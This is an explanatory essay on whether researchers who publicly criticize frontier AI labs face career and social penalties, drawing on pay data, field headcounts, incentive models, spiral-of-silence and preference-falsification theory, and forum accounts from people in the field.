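# Career and social costs for researchers who publicly criticize AI labs

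## Who criticizes AI labs, and what they could lose

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable artificial intelligence systems. People in the field call them frontier labs, or just labs. Researchers at universities, nonprofits and government institutes study what the labs build and sometimes criticize them in public. People often suspect that these researchers hold back criticism because a lab may be their next employer and some of their friends already work at one.

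A former OpenAI employee gave the online publication Transformer an unflattering account of how the company vets its researchers' papers before release. He asked for anonymity because he worried about professional retaliation. The Transformer article that quotes him, *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, does not report any retaliation against him or include a response from OpenAI.

His request for anonymity is good evidence that researchers fear a penalty for criticizing a lab, but weak evidence that anyone imposes one. People often confuse the two. He may know of colleagues who suffered for speaking, or he may be guessing, and as long as he stays anonymous, nobody can find out what would have happened to him if he had spoken under his own name.

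### What the terms mean

An *outside researcher* is someone who studies AI or its risks and does not work for a frontier lab. This includes doctoral students, professors, nonprofit staff, civil servants, people living on grants, and former lab employees who continue their research elsewhere. A *public criticism* is a negative judgment of a named lab's conduct, plans or leaders. For example, a doctoral student makes a public criticism if she discovers that a lab left an awkward test result out of its safety report, publishes the finding under her own name, and concludes that the lab misled its users. An essay on the dangers of AI in general would not count.

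Before publishing, she may reckon that the lab will now never hire her. The job she expects to lose is a *feared cost*, and it remains one even if the lab's recruiters would not have cared. If she leaves the essay in a drawer for that reason, she is practicing *self-censorship*. (If she leaves it there because she has come to doubt the finding, she isn't.)

If she publishes after all and a professor drops her from a workshop because of it, she has suffered an *imposed penalty*, a loss that someone actually inflicts on a critic because of the criticism. An imposed penalty is *retaliation* when the criticized lab inflicts it, for instance by cutting off her access to a model. People outside the lab control much of what a critic could lose.

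Real critics fit these categories less neatly. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) "misguided". According to Transformer, whose report includes no response from Anthropic, he attributed the surge to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". He is mainly criticizing a research trend, but he also criticizes a lab in explaining it.

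Some lab employees also criticized AI labs publicly in 2026. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere who openly disagree with company strategy online. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public attack on its safety practices, and several colleagues who stayed endorsed his concerns. An OpenAI spokesperson called the debate inside that company "a good thing". Much of this freedom comes from the scarcity of top researchers, an advantage that a doctoral student looking for a first job doesn't have. Curi writes that the recruiting war of 2025 drove pay packages for the most sought-after researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars, which gave them great leverage over their employers.

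Nearly a quarter of the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement by staff of frontier AI companies, were anonymous. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list on July 28, 2026 and found 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. They may have feared a penalty, but employers' media rules or a dislike of attention could also explain this.

### Jobs

Critics could lose future employment, friendships and shared social life, collaborations, and *community standing*, meaning their reputation among AI safety researchers and funders. Employment is the easiest of these to quantify.

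AI safety is a small field. An independent, organization-by-organization tally from September 2025 listed about 1,100 full-time workers, some 600 in technical safety research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. About 90 of the technical people, or roughly one in seven, worked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Meta. That fraction is uncertain because the tally missed people both inside and outside the labs. It included 40 safety researchers at Anthropic but none of its policy staff, and it listed ten people at a Berkeley research center that gave its own number as about eighteen.

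The same training programs produce AI lab staff and potential critics of the labs. The largest is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which pairs researchers, most of them early in their careers, with experienced mentors for about three months. According to *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, the MATS website as of September 2026, 631 people have taken part since late 2021, and 75% of alumni now work in the field. At the start of 2026, MATS had counted 446 fellows and put the share of alumni working in the field at about 80%. Alumni work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta AI, and also at METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research, nonprofits whose staff may one day criticize those companies.

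The number of graduates who end up at labs is less clear. A review of more than 600 alumni profiles from nine such programs, including MATS, estimated that roughly 30 people, or 4.5%, held lab jobs outside the safety teams in the summer of 2025. The estimate did not count people on the safety teams, where one would expect most safety trainees to go. An older survey, the *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, covered people who finished before the winter of 2023–24. Three of them reported working on AI capabilities, including two at Anthropic who worked on pretraining, the main stage of building a model.

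In a 2023 career review, the advice organization 80,000 Hours rated work at a leading AI lab among the best ways to gain "career capital" in AI, which covers skills, connections and credentials. It called the jobs extremely competitive and advised people who are more sensitive than average to incentives and social pressure to avoid them.

Public criticism could therefore rule out lab jobs that many trainees want to keep as an option, though labs' difficulty hiring is a reason to doubt that they would reject critics. Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, described that difficulty in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Hiring managers tell his organization that they have money and a clear need for people but still find it extremely hard to hire. A lab in that position would lose a researcher it needs by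 turning away a good candidate over an old blog post. It would lose least by rejecting candidates near the hiring bar, whom it can easily replace, so those candidates should worry most if labs do hold criticism against applicants.

### Pay

The best-documented pay figures come from accounts that OpenAI's British subsidiary filed. Ingham (2026) reports in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* that the subsidiary had an average of 110 employees that year and spent £87.3 million on wages and £168 million on share awards. The average salary was therefore about £794,000, and the average total cost per person, with benefits, was about £2.3 million.

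OpenAI's stock-based compensation averages $1.5 million per employee, excluding salary, according to Fore (2026) in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* traces the figure to investor data that the Wall Street Journal reported, covering roughly 4,000 employees. Anthropic is in the same range, with Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, putting the cost of one employee at more than $100,000 a month in November 2026.

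This kind of average is a poor guide to what a junior safety researcher would earn. A few very large pay packages raise it, the British accounts cover sales and marketing as well as research, and the value of the shares depends on what investors think the company is worth. Kidd gave rougher but more relevant estimates on The Cognitive Revolution. He said that safety staff at the labs earn the same as everyone else there. He estimated that a junior software engineer might get about $350,000 and said he would bet that mid-level people and above make more than a million, though he had no private data.

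Pay outside the labs varies widely. Kidd estimates that METR, which tests the labs' models for dangerous abilities, pays more than $300,000 for most roles. He estimated that research scientists at FAR.AI, another safety nonprofit, earn $100,000 to $170,000, but said the figure might be out of date. People in training earn far less. According to Transformer, the average doctoral stipend in computer science was about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff in late 2025. Fellows in the autumn 2026 cohort of MATS receive $5,000 a month, plus housing and meals.

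So how much researchers fear losing depends heavily on their situation. A METR researcher who gives up on ever joining a lab may forgo a lot of equity but little else. A doctoral student who makes the same decision could forgo several times her present income. A professor who doesn't want to leave the university loses nothing this way.

### Collaborators, references and funders

Labs also take part in outside research. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are among the mentors of the autumn 2026 cohort at MATS, and these ties can outlast the program. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic mentored Nina Panickssery in the summer of 2023. She then joined Anthropic as a research scientist and has since mentored trainees herself. Hubinger also mentored Marius Hobbhahn, now chief executive of Apollo Research in London, who told MATS that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened"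 without the program. Nothing suggests that Hobbhahn holds back criticism of Anthropic, but if Apollo published something harsh about the company, it would be criticizing the employer of Hobbhahn's former mentor.

Labs also control access to their models, which researchers want. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study state-of-the-art systems. This is partly mistaken, since some lab employees report having hardly more access than academics. But researchers who believe it will still hesitate to annoy the companies that control the models.

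Community standing is harder to see and possibly more important, because the field hires and funds people through personal connections. Kidd said on The Cognitive Revolution that a published paper and technical skill are not enough to get a job, and that candidates also need references from people whom employers trust. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing members for a new team, told Transformer that a stranger has to be vetted, while someone he already knows is "just so much easier". The AI Alignment Forum, one of the field's main venues, requires new members to first earn "significant trust" from existing ones, and professional work on alignment is not enough.

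These losses can happen without anyone punishing the critic. If jobs go to people with enthusiastic references, a referee who has become slightly less enthusiastic about a former student can cause her to lose a position without mentioning the reason, or perhaps even noticing it. The same network can also protect her, because a critic whose essay impresses people gains standing, and many AI safety researchers are themselves worried about what the labs are doing.

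Funding also comes from a narrow circle. Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of transformative AI, according to an article in Transformer, whose main funder is also Coefficient Giving. The article traces a short chain of personal connections between a lab, an evaluator, a government office and a funder. The evaluator, METR, grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which was founded by Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI employee. When the article was published, Christiano was head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving.

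### Berkeley, San Francisco and London

Much of the field works in Berkeley and San Francisco, which are 13 miles apart and where OpenAI and Anthropic also have their headquarters. Transformer wrote that it was hard to imagine a Bay Area safety researcher without "a handful of close friends, coworkers, and lovers" in the same office or at a frontier lab. In the circles around effective altruism (a philanthropic movement that funds much of AI safety) and the related rationalist community, some researchers only live with, date and talk online to one another.

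That is a reporter's observation, and nobody seems to have surveyed friendships in the field. The reporter's sources mostly thought that people handle the resulting conflicts in good faith. Academics also marry each other, often enough that universities call a couple's search for jobs at the same institution the "two-body problem". AI safety is unusual in that a researcher's partner or flatmate may work for the company whose conduct the researcher studies.

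Training programs increase the overlap between researchers' work and social lives. MATS gives its fellows in Berkeley housing, an office, and catered lunches and dinners, so newcomers spend most of their waking hours with colleagues from the first day. In London it provides an office and a housing stipend. If a young researcher moves across the world for such a program and then criticizes Anthropic or OpenAI, most of the people she knows in the city might resent it.

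London's cluster is smaller, and Google DeepMind has long dominated it. The company has about 2,000 staff in Britain, according to the British Business Excellence Awards, though only a small fraction of them work on safety. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had about 75 people working on AI safety in the September 2025 tally. Apollo Research and several training programs are also in London. The institute recruits from the same pool as the other employers. For example, Joseph Bloom, its head of model transparency, is a MATS alumnus whose mentor was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind.

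AI lab jobs in London are multiplying, and researchers there now have at least two large labs as potential employers, where they once had one. Ingham reports that OpenAI leased a King's Cross office with room for 544 people in April 2026, when it had roughly 200 in the city. City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles* cites figures from the pay-tracking site Levels.fyi that show senior AI engineers at Google in Britain approaching packages of well over £1 million.

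### Proving a penalty

To show that someone penalized a critic, one must identify a loss, link it to the criticism, and compare what happened with what would have happened if the critic had kept quiet.

Even when someone has clearly lost a job, it can be hard to show that criticism was the reason. On October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired three employees. Curi presents the firings as a signal that the company will tolerate only so much dissent. OpenAI accused the three of mishandling sensitive information and said they had broken the "deep level of trust" that keeping its systems safe requires. To show that criticism led to the firings, one would need to know whether the three had criticized the company and whether that influenced the managers who made the decision. One would also need to compare them with employees who handled information in the same way but had never complained. If OpenAI fired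 those employees too, the criticism probably made no difference.

Outside researchers can seldom point to such a visible loss. If a lab doesn't reply to an application, it may be because of the applicant's essay about the lab, or because the lab had too many other applications. Most applicants are rejected. Kidd recalled on The Cognitive Revolution that the Anthropic Fellows research fellowship accepted roughly 2% of applicants.

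If fifty public critics, each exactly as strong as the average candidate, applied to a program with that 2% acceptance rate, and the program ignored their criticism, the chance that all fifty would be rejected is 0.98^50, or about 36%. Fifty rejections in a row would therefore look damning but be quite compatible with fair treatment. The chance drops below 5% only at the 149th consecutive rejection, and it is hard to imagine that many public critics applying to one program in a field of little more than a thousand people.

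The calculation changes if the critics were stronger candidates. If each had a one-in-five chance of being hired on merit, the probability of fourteen straight rejections would be under 5%. But someone would have to establish that they were that strong, and the people best placed to judge are the ones who rejected them. Critics may also differ from other applicants in ways that matter for the job, such as how much they want it.

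A critic's later success is just as hard to interpret, because she may have found a good job at a nonprofit but missed a better one at a lab.

Documents can link a penalty to criticism in a single case. One example is an email in which a hiring manager cites a researcher's critical essay as a reason for rejection. A legal demand that names the criticism likewise links it to the burden of answering the demand. Without such a document, an outside researcher who suspects a penalty will usually be unable to prove it, and a lab that imposed none will find it about as hard to prove that it didn't.

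## Why fear of a penalty can silence people even if none is imposed

When a researcher publishes a sound criticism of a lab, users learn about a risk, regulators learn what to ask, and other researchers avoid building on a bad result, but she can't charge any of them for it. Economists call such criticism a *public good*. People tend to supply too little of a public good because everyone benefits from it whether or not they helped pay for it.

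Suppose a million people, including a researcher, use a lab's model, and exposing a misleading safety report is worth one dollar to each of them. Publishing the exposé would do a million dollars' worth of good, but the researcher would receive only one dollar of that. If she expects to lose $50,000 by publishing, she is better off keeping quiet, even though the public would gain twenty times what she loses. She may also hope that someone else who noticed the same flaw will publish it, while that person hopes the same of her.

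Critics do get something in return, such as readers, a reputation for independence, or the satisfaction of having said what they think. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader named Linch pointed out that Ngo, an AI researcher, had a conflict of interest, and Ngo disclosed it within the hour. Linch then received many approval votes, a small reward for a comment that benefited others. Another reader thought Linch deserved them because some people in that community would hesitate to raise such a thing for fear of looking like troublemakers.

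The argument also applies only to accurate criticism. Someone who makes a false accusation may gain attention while the lab and misled readers bear the harm, so the same incentives could produce too little careful criticism and too much careless criticism.

### The expected loss

If the only thing at stake is a future job, a researcher can estimate what criticism would cost her:

expected loss = (fall in the chance of a job offer) × (value of the job)

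The value of the job here is how much better it is than the researcher's best alternative. In an invented example, a lab job would pay her $1 million more over four years than that alternative, and she has a 20% chance of an offer. If she thinks criticism would lower that chance to 15%, her expected loss is 0.05 × $1 million, or $50,000. If she thinks the lab would never hire a critic, her expected loss is 0.20 × $1 million, or $200,000.

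Now suppose that publishing is worth $100,000 to her in satisfaction and reputation. She publishes if she holds the first belief and keeps quiet if she holds the second. Because she acts on her belief rather than the lab's actual policy, she may keep quiet out of fear even if the lab would have hired her anyway.

A researcher who keeps quiet because she expects a penalty never finds out how the lab would have reacted, so a mistaken expectation usually goes uncorrected. The lab could announce that it welcomes applications from critics, but she would have trouble checking the promise, because rejected applicants seldom learn the reason.

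Her expected loss also depends on how likely she was to get an offer, since criticism can't reduce that chance below zero. It is at most $20,000 if she had a 2% chance and up to $600,000 if she had a 60% chance, though a lab has more reason to overlook an unfriendly essay by someone it badly wants to hire.

Pay is only part of the job's value. Krueger, the Montreal professor, told Transformer that some researchers feel their work is less relevant without access to the models. Someone who feels this way would value a lab job at more than the difference in salary. The formula also omits friendships, grants, references and losses to other people. For example, a nonprofit director might worry that her criticism would hurt her staff's prospects.

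Researchers may be overestimating these losses. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares argues that people who worry about AI are too timid, and that blunt statements go over better than they expect. The institute is a nonprofit that warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Soares had been collecting endorsements for a book that bluntly argues the same. He thinks he and his co-author approached seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement, and one said there was no time to read it, which Soares says may have been a polite way of showing disinterest.

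This is encouraging evidence about people outside AI, but few national security professionals hope to work at a lab, and endorsing a book about AI danger is different from criticizing a named company. Most of the people in AI whom Soares approached declined to comment. They may have feared a penalty, disagreed with the book, or not wanted to endorse anything.

### Why few penalties are visible

In another example with invented numbers, 20 of 100 outside researchers don't want a lab job, and 15 of those 20 criticize labs publicly. Of the 80 who do want one, only 4 criticize labs publicly. A journalist who interviews all 19 critics will find 15 who have lost no lab job over their criticism, because they never applied for one, and only 4 whom a lab could turn down.

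Suppose each of those four critics would have had a 20% chance of an offer, and criticism halves it. The expected number of hires among them falls from 0.8 to 0.4, a difference nobody could detect. The chance that the labs hire none of them is 41% (0.8^4) if the labs ignore the criticism and 66% (0.9^4) if they penalize it. So even if none of the four gets a job, that is only weak evidence that the labs held their criticism against them.

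A study would need roughly 200 critics who applied and 200 similar applicants who had kept quiet to have an 80% chance of detecting that criticism had cut applicants' success rate from 20% to 10%, at the usual 5% significance threshold. Those 400 people would be more than a third of the field's roughly 1,100 full-time workers.

In this example, most critics have no lab job to lose. This is a *selection effect*, a distortion that arises because the people one can observe differ from those one can't. A forum commenter described the field similarly in 2024, writing that strong criticism came only from people who had given up on working at the labs.

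A more frightening penalty would leave even less evidence. If everyone believed that a single critical essay would end their chances, perhaps none of the 80 would write one. The number of critics rejected for their views would then be zero, just as it would be if no lab had ever held criticism against anybody.

One could estimate how many people fear has silenced by comparing the two groups. If the 80 job-seekers criticized labs as freely as the other 20 people, there would be 60 critics among them, 56 more than there are. But people who want to work at a lab probably think better of it than people who don't, so fear is unlikely to account for all 56.

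### How one case can affect many people

A *chilling effect* is self-censorship by people who have faced no penalty themselves but have seen or imagined others being penalized. One well-known case can make everyone who hears of it expect more harm from speaking out, even if they have misunderstood the case. An outside researcher who suspects that OpenAI fired the three employees in October 2026 for dissent may become more careful about criticizing the company, even if OpenAI's account is true.

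A few examples can change what people believe about the views of those around them. In an experiment on opinions about evicting violent immigrants, Zerback and Fawzi (2016), in *Can online exemplars trigger a spiral of silence?*, found that a fairly small number of online posts considerably changed how much public support people thought the policy had. The experiment tested perceptions of public opinion, and people may judge the risk of punishment differently. If researchers judge that risk in a similar way, though, two or three stories about critics who lost something might influence them more than the many critics to whom nothing happened, since nobody tells stories about those critics.

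### Preference falsification

The economist Timur Kuran developed a theory of how a whole society can hide what it thinks. He calls the behavior *preference falsification* and defines it as "the selection of a public preference that differs from one's private preference" (from his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*). This can go further than self-censorship. For example, a researcher who thinks a lab is reckless might tell people at a party that its safety work is excellent.

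In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), Kuran set out to explain why some revolutions take everyone by surprise. In September 1977, for example, sixteen months before the Iranian monarchy fell, a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately told associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive the unrest.

In Kuran's model, a government and an opposition compete for public support. Each person has a private preference x, between 0 (entirely for the government) and 1 (entirely for the opposition), and chooses a public preference y to get the highest value of

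V(y | x) = R(y) + N(y | x)

R is the reputational benefit of taking a position in public. It grows with the share of people who publicly take the same side, because supporters give one another company, help and a sense of importance. N is the benefit of integrity, which is greatest when a person's public and private preferences match. The formula leaves out what the person would gain from a change of government. As in the earlier public-good problem, one individual has almost no influence on whether the government changes, so Kuran assumes that people take the outcome as given and choose a public position by their personal gains and losses.

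People therefore watch each other. Those who dislike the government most will switch sides first, because they find hiding their views hardest to bear, but even they may wait until the opposition looks big enough. In one of Kuran's examples, a fifth of the population, weighted by influence, fully supports the opposition in private, but nobody supports it in public. If people came to expect its share of public support to exceed 15%, the most committed would declare themselves. Their example would bring in the less committed, and so on until everyone had switched. In another example the tipping point is 50%, and in a third no change in expectations is enough to start a revolt.

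Much depends on whether anyone is willing to speak first. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled this by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. If everyone in a group of 100 will speak up only after one other person has, nobody speaks. If their thresholds instead run from 0 to 99, the person with a threshold of 0 speaks first, a second person follows, and eventually all 100 speak, even though this group is much less willing on average.

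Some evidence suggests that people misjudge each other in this way. *Power Lies Trembling*, an essay reviewing Kuran's book, repeats its example of a 1970s study in which 18% of white Americans favored racial segregation but as many as 47% believed that most white Americans did. The study shows a large error about other people's opinions, but it doesn't show that fear kept opponents of segregation quiet, since people can be wrong about their neighbors for many reasons.

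Kuran's historical cases have a similar weakness. In *Now out of Never*, he argued that East Europeans who hid their dislike of communism misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of a successful uprising in 1989. The account is plausible, but he gave it after the event, and the private opinions it relies on are by definition hard to observe. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) tested the theory with a computer simulation. After some refinement, the model could produce sudden collapses that were possible but rare, and their likelihood depended on how much the simulated people knew about each other. A simulation can show that the theory is coherent, but not that real people behave this way.

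AI researchers can also stay neutral, whereas Kuran assumed for simplicity that everyone publicly backs one side or the other. A researcher who dislikes a lab's conduct can work on something else and never mention it. *Power Lies Trembling* points out that most people are noncommittal about most issues, and that adding neutrality as a third choice can leave a threshold model with no stable outcome. Simple threshold models also assume that everyone has equal influence, whereas researchers mostly respond to the people around them. A doctoral student in Berkeley may care far more about what her flatmates think than about the opinion of a professor she has never met.

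After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, colleagues endorsed his concerns, as a threshold model would predict. But they may also have been reacting to the same practices he was, and might have spoken anyway.

### The spiral of silence

Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann, a German public opinion researcher, developed a related theory while studying an election. According to AURA Lab's *Spiral of Silence*, voting intentions for the two main parties were level in the 1965 West German election, but expectations about who would win swung sharply. Noelle-Neumann attributed the gap to changes in which opinions seemed popular, and published the theory in 1974.

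Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann argued that people fear social isolation, so they keep track of which opinions are gaining and losing ground. Those who think they are in a shrinking minority speak less. Their opinion then looks rarer than it is, which leads more of its holders to keep quiet. AURA Lab gives the example of an employee who doubts a new initiative at work, feels outnumbered, and nods along. Several colleagues do the same. Each takes the others' silence for agreement, and the initiative appears to have unanimous support.

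The main objection to the theory is that the measured effect is small. *The “Spiral of Silence” Revisited* (2018) combined 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.10 between the support people perceived for their opinion and their willingness to express it. This means the two share about 1% of their variation (0.10 squared). The paper nevertheless concludes that the relationship is stronger and more robust than researchers had thought, partly because it was no weaker online and didn't depend on how a study measured it.

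The correlation was much higher, at 0.34, or about 12% of the variation, when people talked with family, friends or neighbors about issues that touch their own lives. This could be the more relevant figure for a young safety researcher in the Bay Area, who may well discuss Anthropic with friends who work there, although the studies were about political opinions, not judgments of a friend's employer.

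Another objection is that the theory describes silence growing over time, but studies usually question people only once. Bodor reviewed 32 such studies in 2012 and concluded that 28 had ignored timing. A correlation from a single survey could also reflect the reverse cause, since people who talk freely about their opinions may hear more agreement and conclude that the opinions are popular. People with strong opinions are also harder to silence, and someone who has spent months investigating a lab is likely to have strong opinions about it.

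### Other reasons for silence

Many researchers who never criticize a lab stay silent for reasons other than fear. Some of these reasons came up in *Safety researchers should take public stance*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong about whether safety staff inside the labs should publicly oppose the race to build superintelligence. The participants included lab employees, whose position differs from that of outside researchers, but outsiders could have the same reasons.

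The simplest explanation for researchers' silence is that they agree with the lab, or at least disagree with its critics. A Google DeepMind researcher who declined to take the recommended stance thought that a ban on superintelligence was politically unrealistic and that other policies would do more good. He asked readers to remember that "disagreement is also a plausible hypothesis" before concluding that he was corrupt.

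Others believe that private feedback works better. The same DeepMind researcher recommended raising concerns in internal memos and company channels. He expected public statements to go unnoticed or to annoy colleagues and reduce his influence. Another participant replied that if everyone with influence reasons this way, world leaders who look to the labs for signs of danger will never see any. The DeepMind researcher's argument is partly about tactics, but losing influence is also a feared consequence, so one person can avoid public criticism for both reasons. An Anthropic employee in the discussion said that he regularly expressed such views inside the company and didn't find that it hurt him socially, though he wouldn't assume the same of other labs.

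Some people stay silent because they lack the time or the knowledge. One participant planned to write a longer explanation of his objections to a pause but said he had to find the time. Transformer reports that the time it takes to write papers deters safety researchers who expect human-level AI soon. Serious criticism of a lab can take as long to write as a paper, and critics often lack information that only the lab has.

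Finally, someone may avoid criticizing a lab out of politeness to a friend who works there, such as a former flatmate, even if they expect no penalty. Few safety researchers are as distant from the labs as the staff of the charity evaluator GiveWell were from the charities they assessed. When GiveWell began publishing its assessments, its staff weren't friends with the charities' leaders.

Each of these explanations predicts something that would be surprising if one of the others were the whole story:

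| Reason for silence | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Fear of losing a lab job | Researchers become more critical once they get tenure or give up on working at a lab, even if their friendships and their opinion of the lab haven't changed. |
| Agreement with the lab | They judge the lab as favorably in an anonymous survey as they do in public. |
| Belief in private feedback | They send the lab harsh criticism under their own names, and publish it if the lab ignores them. |
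| Lack of time or knowledge | They are just as quiet about labs where they have no friends and would never work, and will put their names to a critical letter that someone else has researched and written. |
| Courtesy to friends | They go easy on the labs where their friends work, including labs they would never join, and become more critical when those friends leave. |

A researcher who criticizes a lab more harshly when she is anonymous might be protecting her career, but she might also be sparing a friend's feelings. Anonymous criticism is therefore limited evidence of why she holds back in public. Harsh criticism sent privately to the lab under her own name is more informative, because someone who is afraid that the lab will reject her has little reason to send it.

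Wanting a job can also change what a person thinks. A researcher who hopes to join a lab may gradually and sincerely come to view its conduct more favorably. She would give the same favorable answer in an anonymous survey and be counted as someone who simply agrees with the lab. Researchers have tried to measure this effect in other professions, where they can compare people's judgments with what happened later.

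## What researchers say holds them back

Researchers who describe these pressures in their own words mostly do so in forum comments. In the fullest list, from May 2024, a LessWrong commenter named five things that discourage criticism of AI labs: the labs' "soft power", jobs, money, reputation, and the field's respect for "good judgment". The commenter had spent time in the field's circles in the Bay Area, London and Washington.

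### Five reasons and a reply

The commenter thought that people underestimate the labs' soft power, especially in the Bay Area, where outside researchers and lab staff mix socially. The commenter also said that many newcomers hope to work at a lab one day and believe that a reputation for criticizing labs would end their chances. The commenter thought they were right, but gave no example of a lab rejecting a critic.

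The commenter wrote that the labs and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) controlled a very large share of the field's funds. The commenter thought people were right to see Open Philanthropy as favoring strategies that suited the labs, and said the way people talked about the two changed noticeably when funding became scarcer.

The other two reasons concern researchers' standing in their community. Groups that criticized labs, or wanted to take their worries to politicians and the public, acquired labels such as "unilateralist" (someone who acts alone in ways that affect everyone else), "not serious" and "untrustworthy". The field also gives jobs and status to people with good judgment. Because nobody can measure judgment, researchers may worry that an unpopular opinion will be taken as a sign of bad judgment.

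Most of the commenter's account describes other people. In their one personal anecdote, they described getting better at evaluating and criticizing labs after spending more time with people in London and Washington, who had weaker ties to the labs. The commenter may have escaped social pressure, or their views may have changed without making them more willing to speak out. They also acknowledged that someone who moved in the opposite direction might have felt the same improvement.

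Zach Stein-Perlman, who publicly criticized the labs himself through AI Lab Watch, a website that scored them on safety, replied that he agreed about soft power and partly about jobs. He wrote that people often don't criticize labs publicly because they worry about the effects on themselves, their organizations or people associated with them. He disagreed about money because he was "pretty sure" that Open Philanthropy likes good criticism of the labs, though he wouldn't comment on how others perceived it. He didn't think he understood the point about good judgment. On reputation, he thought most complaints about Conjecture, a London company that was one of the groups in question, were legitimate.

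He himself had received overwhelmingly positive feedback on his scorecard from senior people in AI safety. He acknowledged a selection effect in the feedback he heard, but he was quite sure that most of them supported such work. He also wished the commenter would think of the work as "evaluation", because noticing what labs do well often helps and criticism isn't automatically good.

The commenter offered three explanations for this warm reception: the scorecard didn't really threaten the labs' interests, least of all those of Anthropic, which ranked first; criticizing labs had become somewhat less taboo over the past year; and effective altruists respond better to detailed ratings than to an attack on a whole strategy. If the first explanation is right, we can't infer much from the scorecard's reception about how people would treat a critic who threatened the labs more. A scorecard that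 ranked Anthropic last would have been a better test of that.

Stein-Perlman agreed that people are afraid, and his view is persuasive because his own experience was different. He had criticized the labs under his own name and received praise for it, but he still believed that worry kept other people quiet.

### Funders

Several accounts from 2023 describe fear of funders. A LessWrong staff member who had moved to Berkeley about half a year earlier was repeatedly surprised to hear that people were holding back criticism, often because they feared annoying an important funder. The staff member accepted that critics could lose money by speaking but thought that people overestimate the risk. The staff member also argued that silence protects a vindictive funder, because others can only discover that a funder punishes accurate criticism if someone publishes such criticism and then visibly goes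 without a grant.

The staff member admitted to being in an unusually safe position. As a former software engineer with long experience in industry, they could return to that work if every employer and grantmaker in the field turned hostile. Many of the people keeping quiet had no such alternative.

Another writer was nervous about funders, even though he had done some funding work, knew many of them personally and respected most of them. There were only a few, and their opinions seemed highly correlated, so upsetting one could feel like a lifetime ban from senior positions in effective altruism. He thought the main risk of calling out OpenAI and DeepMind, by contrast, was a public backlash rather than anger inside the community.

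A blogger who regularly attacks effective altruism's ideas replied to him with a more positive account. Effective altruists often invited the blogger to speak at their events, and seemed more tolerant of critics than the blogger's other communities. Even so, the blogger had been frightened at times and couldn't rule out being punished in the future.

These accounts are about effective altruism in general, so they are only indirect evidence about AI labs. But many outside researchers depend on grants from the same few funders. A researcher who believes her funder is close to a lab may fear losing her grant if she criticizes the lab, even if she never wants to work there.

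### What lab employees may say

Lab employees describe more formal limits. The former OpenAI employee who spoke anonymously to Transformer remembered policy, communications and legal staff searching papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. Most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look. Researchers who expected the reviewers to block a paper wondered why they should spend so much time on the project. This kind of self-censorship is especially hard to detect because there is no suppressed manuscript to find.

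Jacob Hilton, who did research at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023 and now runs the Alignment Research Center, gave Transformer a milder account under his own name. He said he had been fairly well insulated from commercial pressure, but suspected this would be harder now. Both accounts may be accurate, since the two men may have worked in different years or on different subjects.

In the 2025 LessWrong debate about whether safety researchers should take a public stance, the Google DeepMind researcher who declined to call for a ban on superintelligence explained how he thought an employee could lose permission to speak to the media. He assumed that large companies let people give interviews only if they trust them not to cause embarrassing headlines. Communications departments often demand the right to edit a podcast, and the hosts agree because they want more guests from the company. Someone who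 causes trouble may get a warning the first time and lose permission after that.

He doubted that a company would fire anyone for a single remark. It might fire an employee who repeatedly went on prominent podcasts, against instructions, to say inflammatory things, but he wasn't confident even of that. He thought there was a good chance nobody would notice a provocative tweet or a post on an obscure blog.

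He was describing how he thinks such companies work, and he named nobody who had lost permission. But he also said that when an interview isn't purely technical, he is careful with the more provocative points, says only true things, and avoids topics where he has nothing worthwhile to say. It made him "kinda sad" that listeners might think he was fully speaking his mind. This is an unusually clear admission of self-censorship from someone who considers the arrangement normal and worth accepting.

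The participant arguing with him, who wanted a halt to AI development, found the arrangement much more troubling. He thought that if a lab withdrew a researcher's permission over a casual mention that the race was crazy, it would be using its safety research to make the race look acceptable, and the researcher could probably do more good elsewhere. An Anthropic employee who joined the discussion thought people at labs were "a bit cagier" than they should be. Another participant opposed a ban or a pause but wanted OpenAI and other labs to let their employees argue for one.

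Outside researchers don't need a lab's permission to give an interview, but they may still worry about how the lab would react. Unlike employees, who can ask the communications department, they have to guess.

### Insiders who spoke up in 2026

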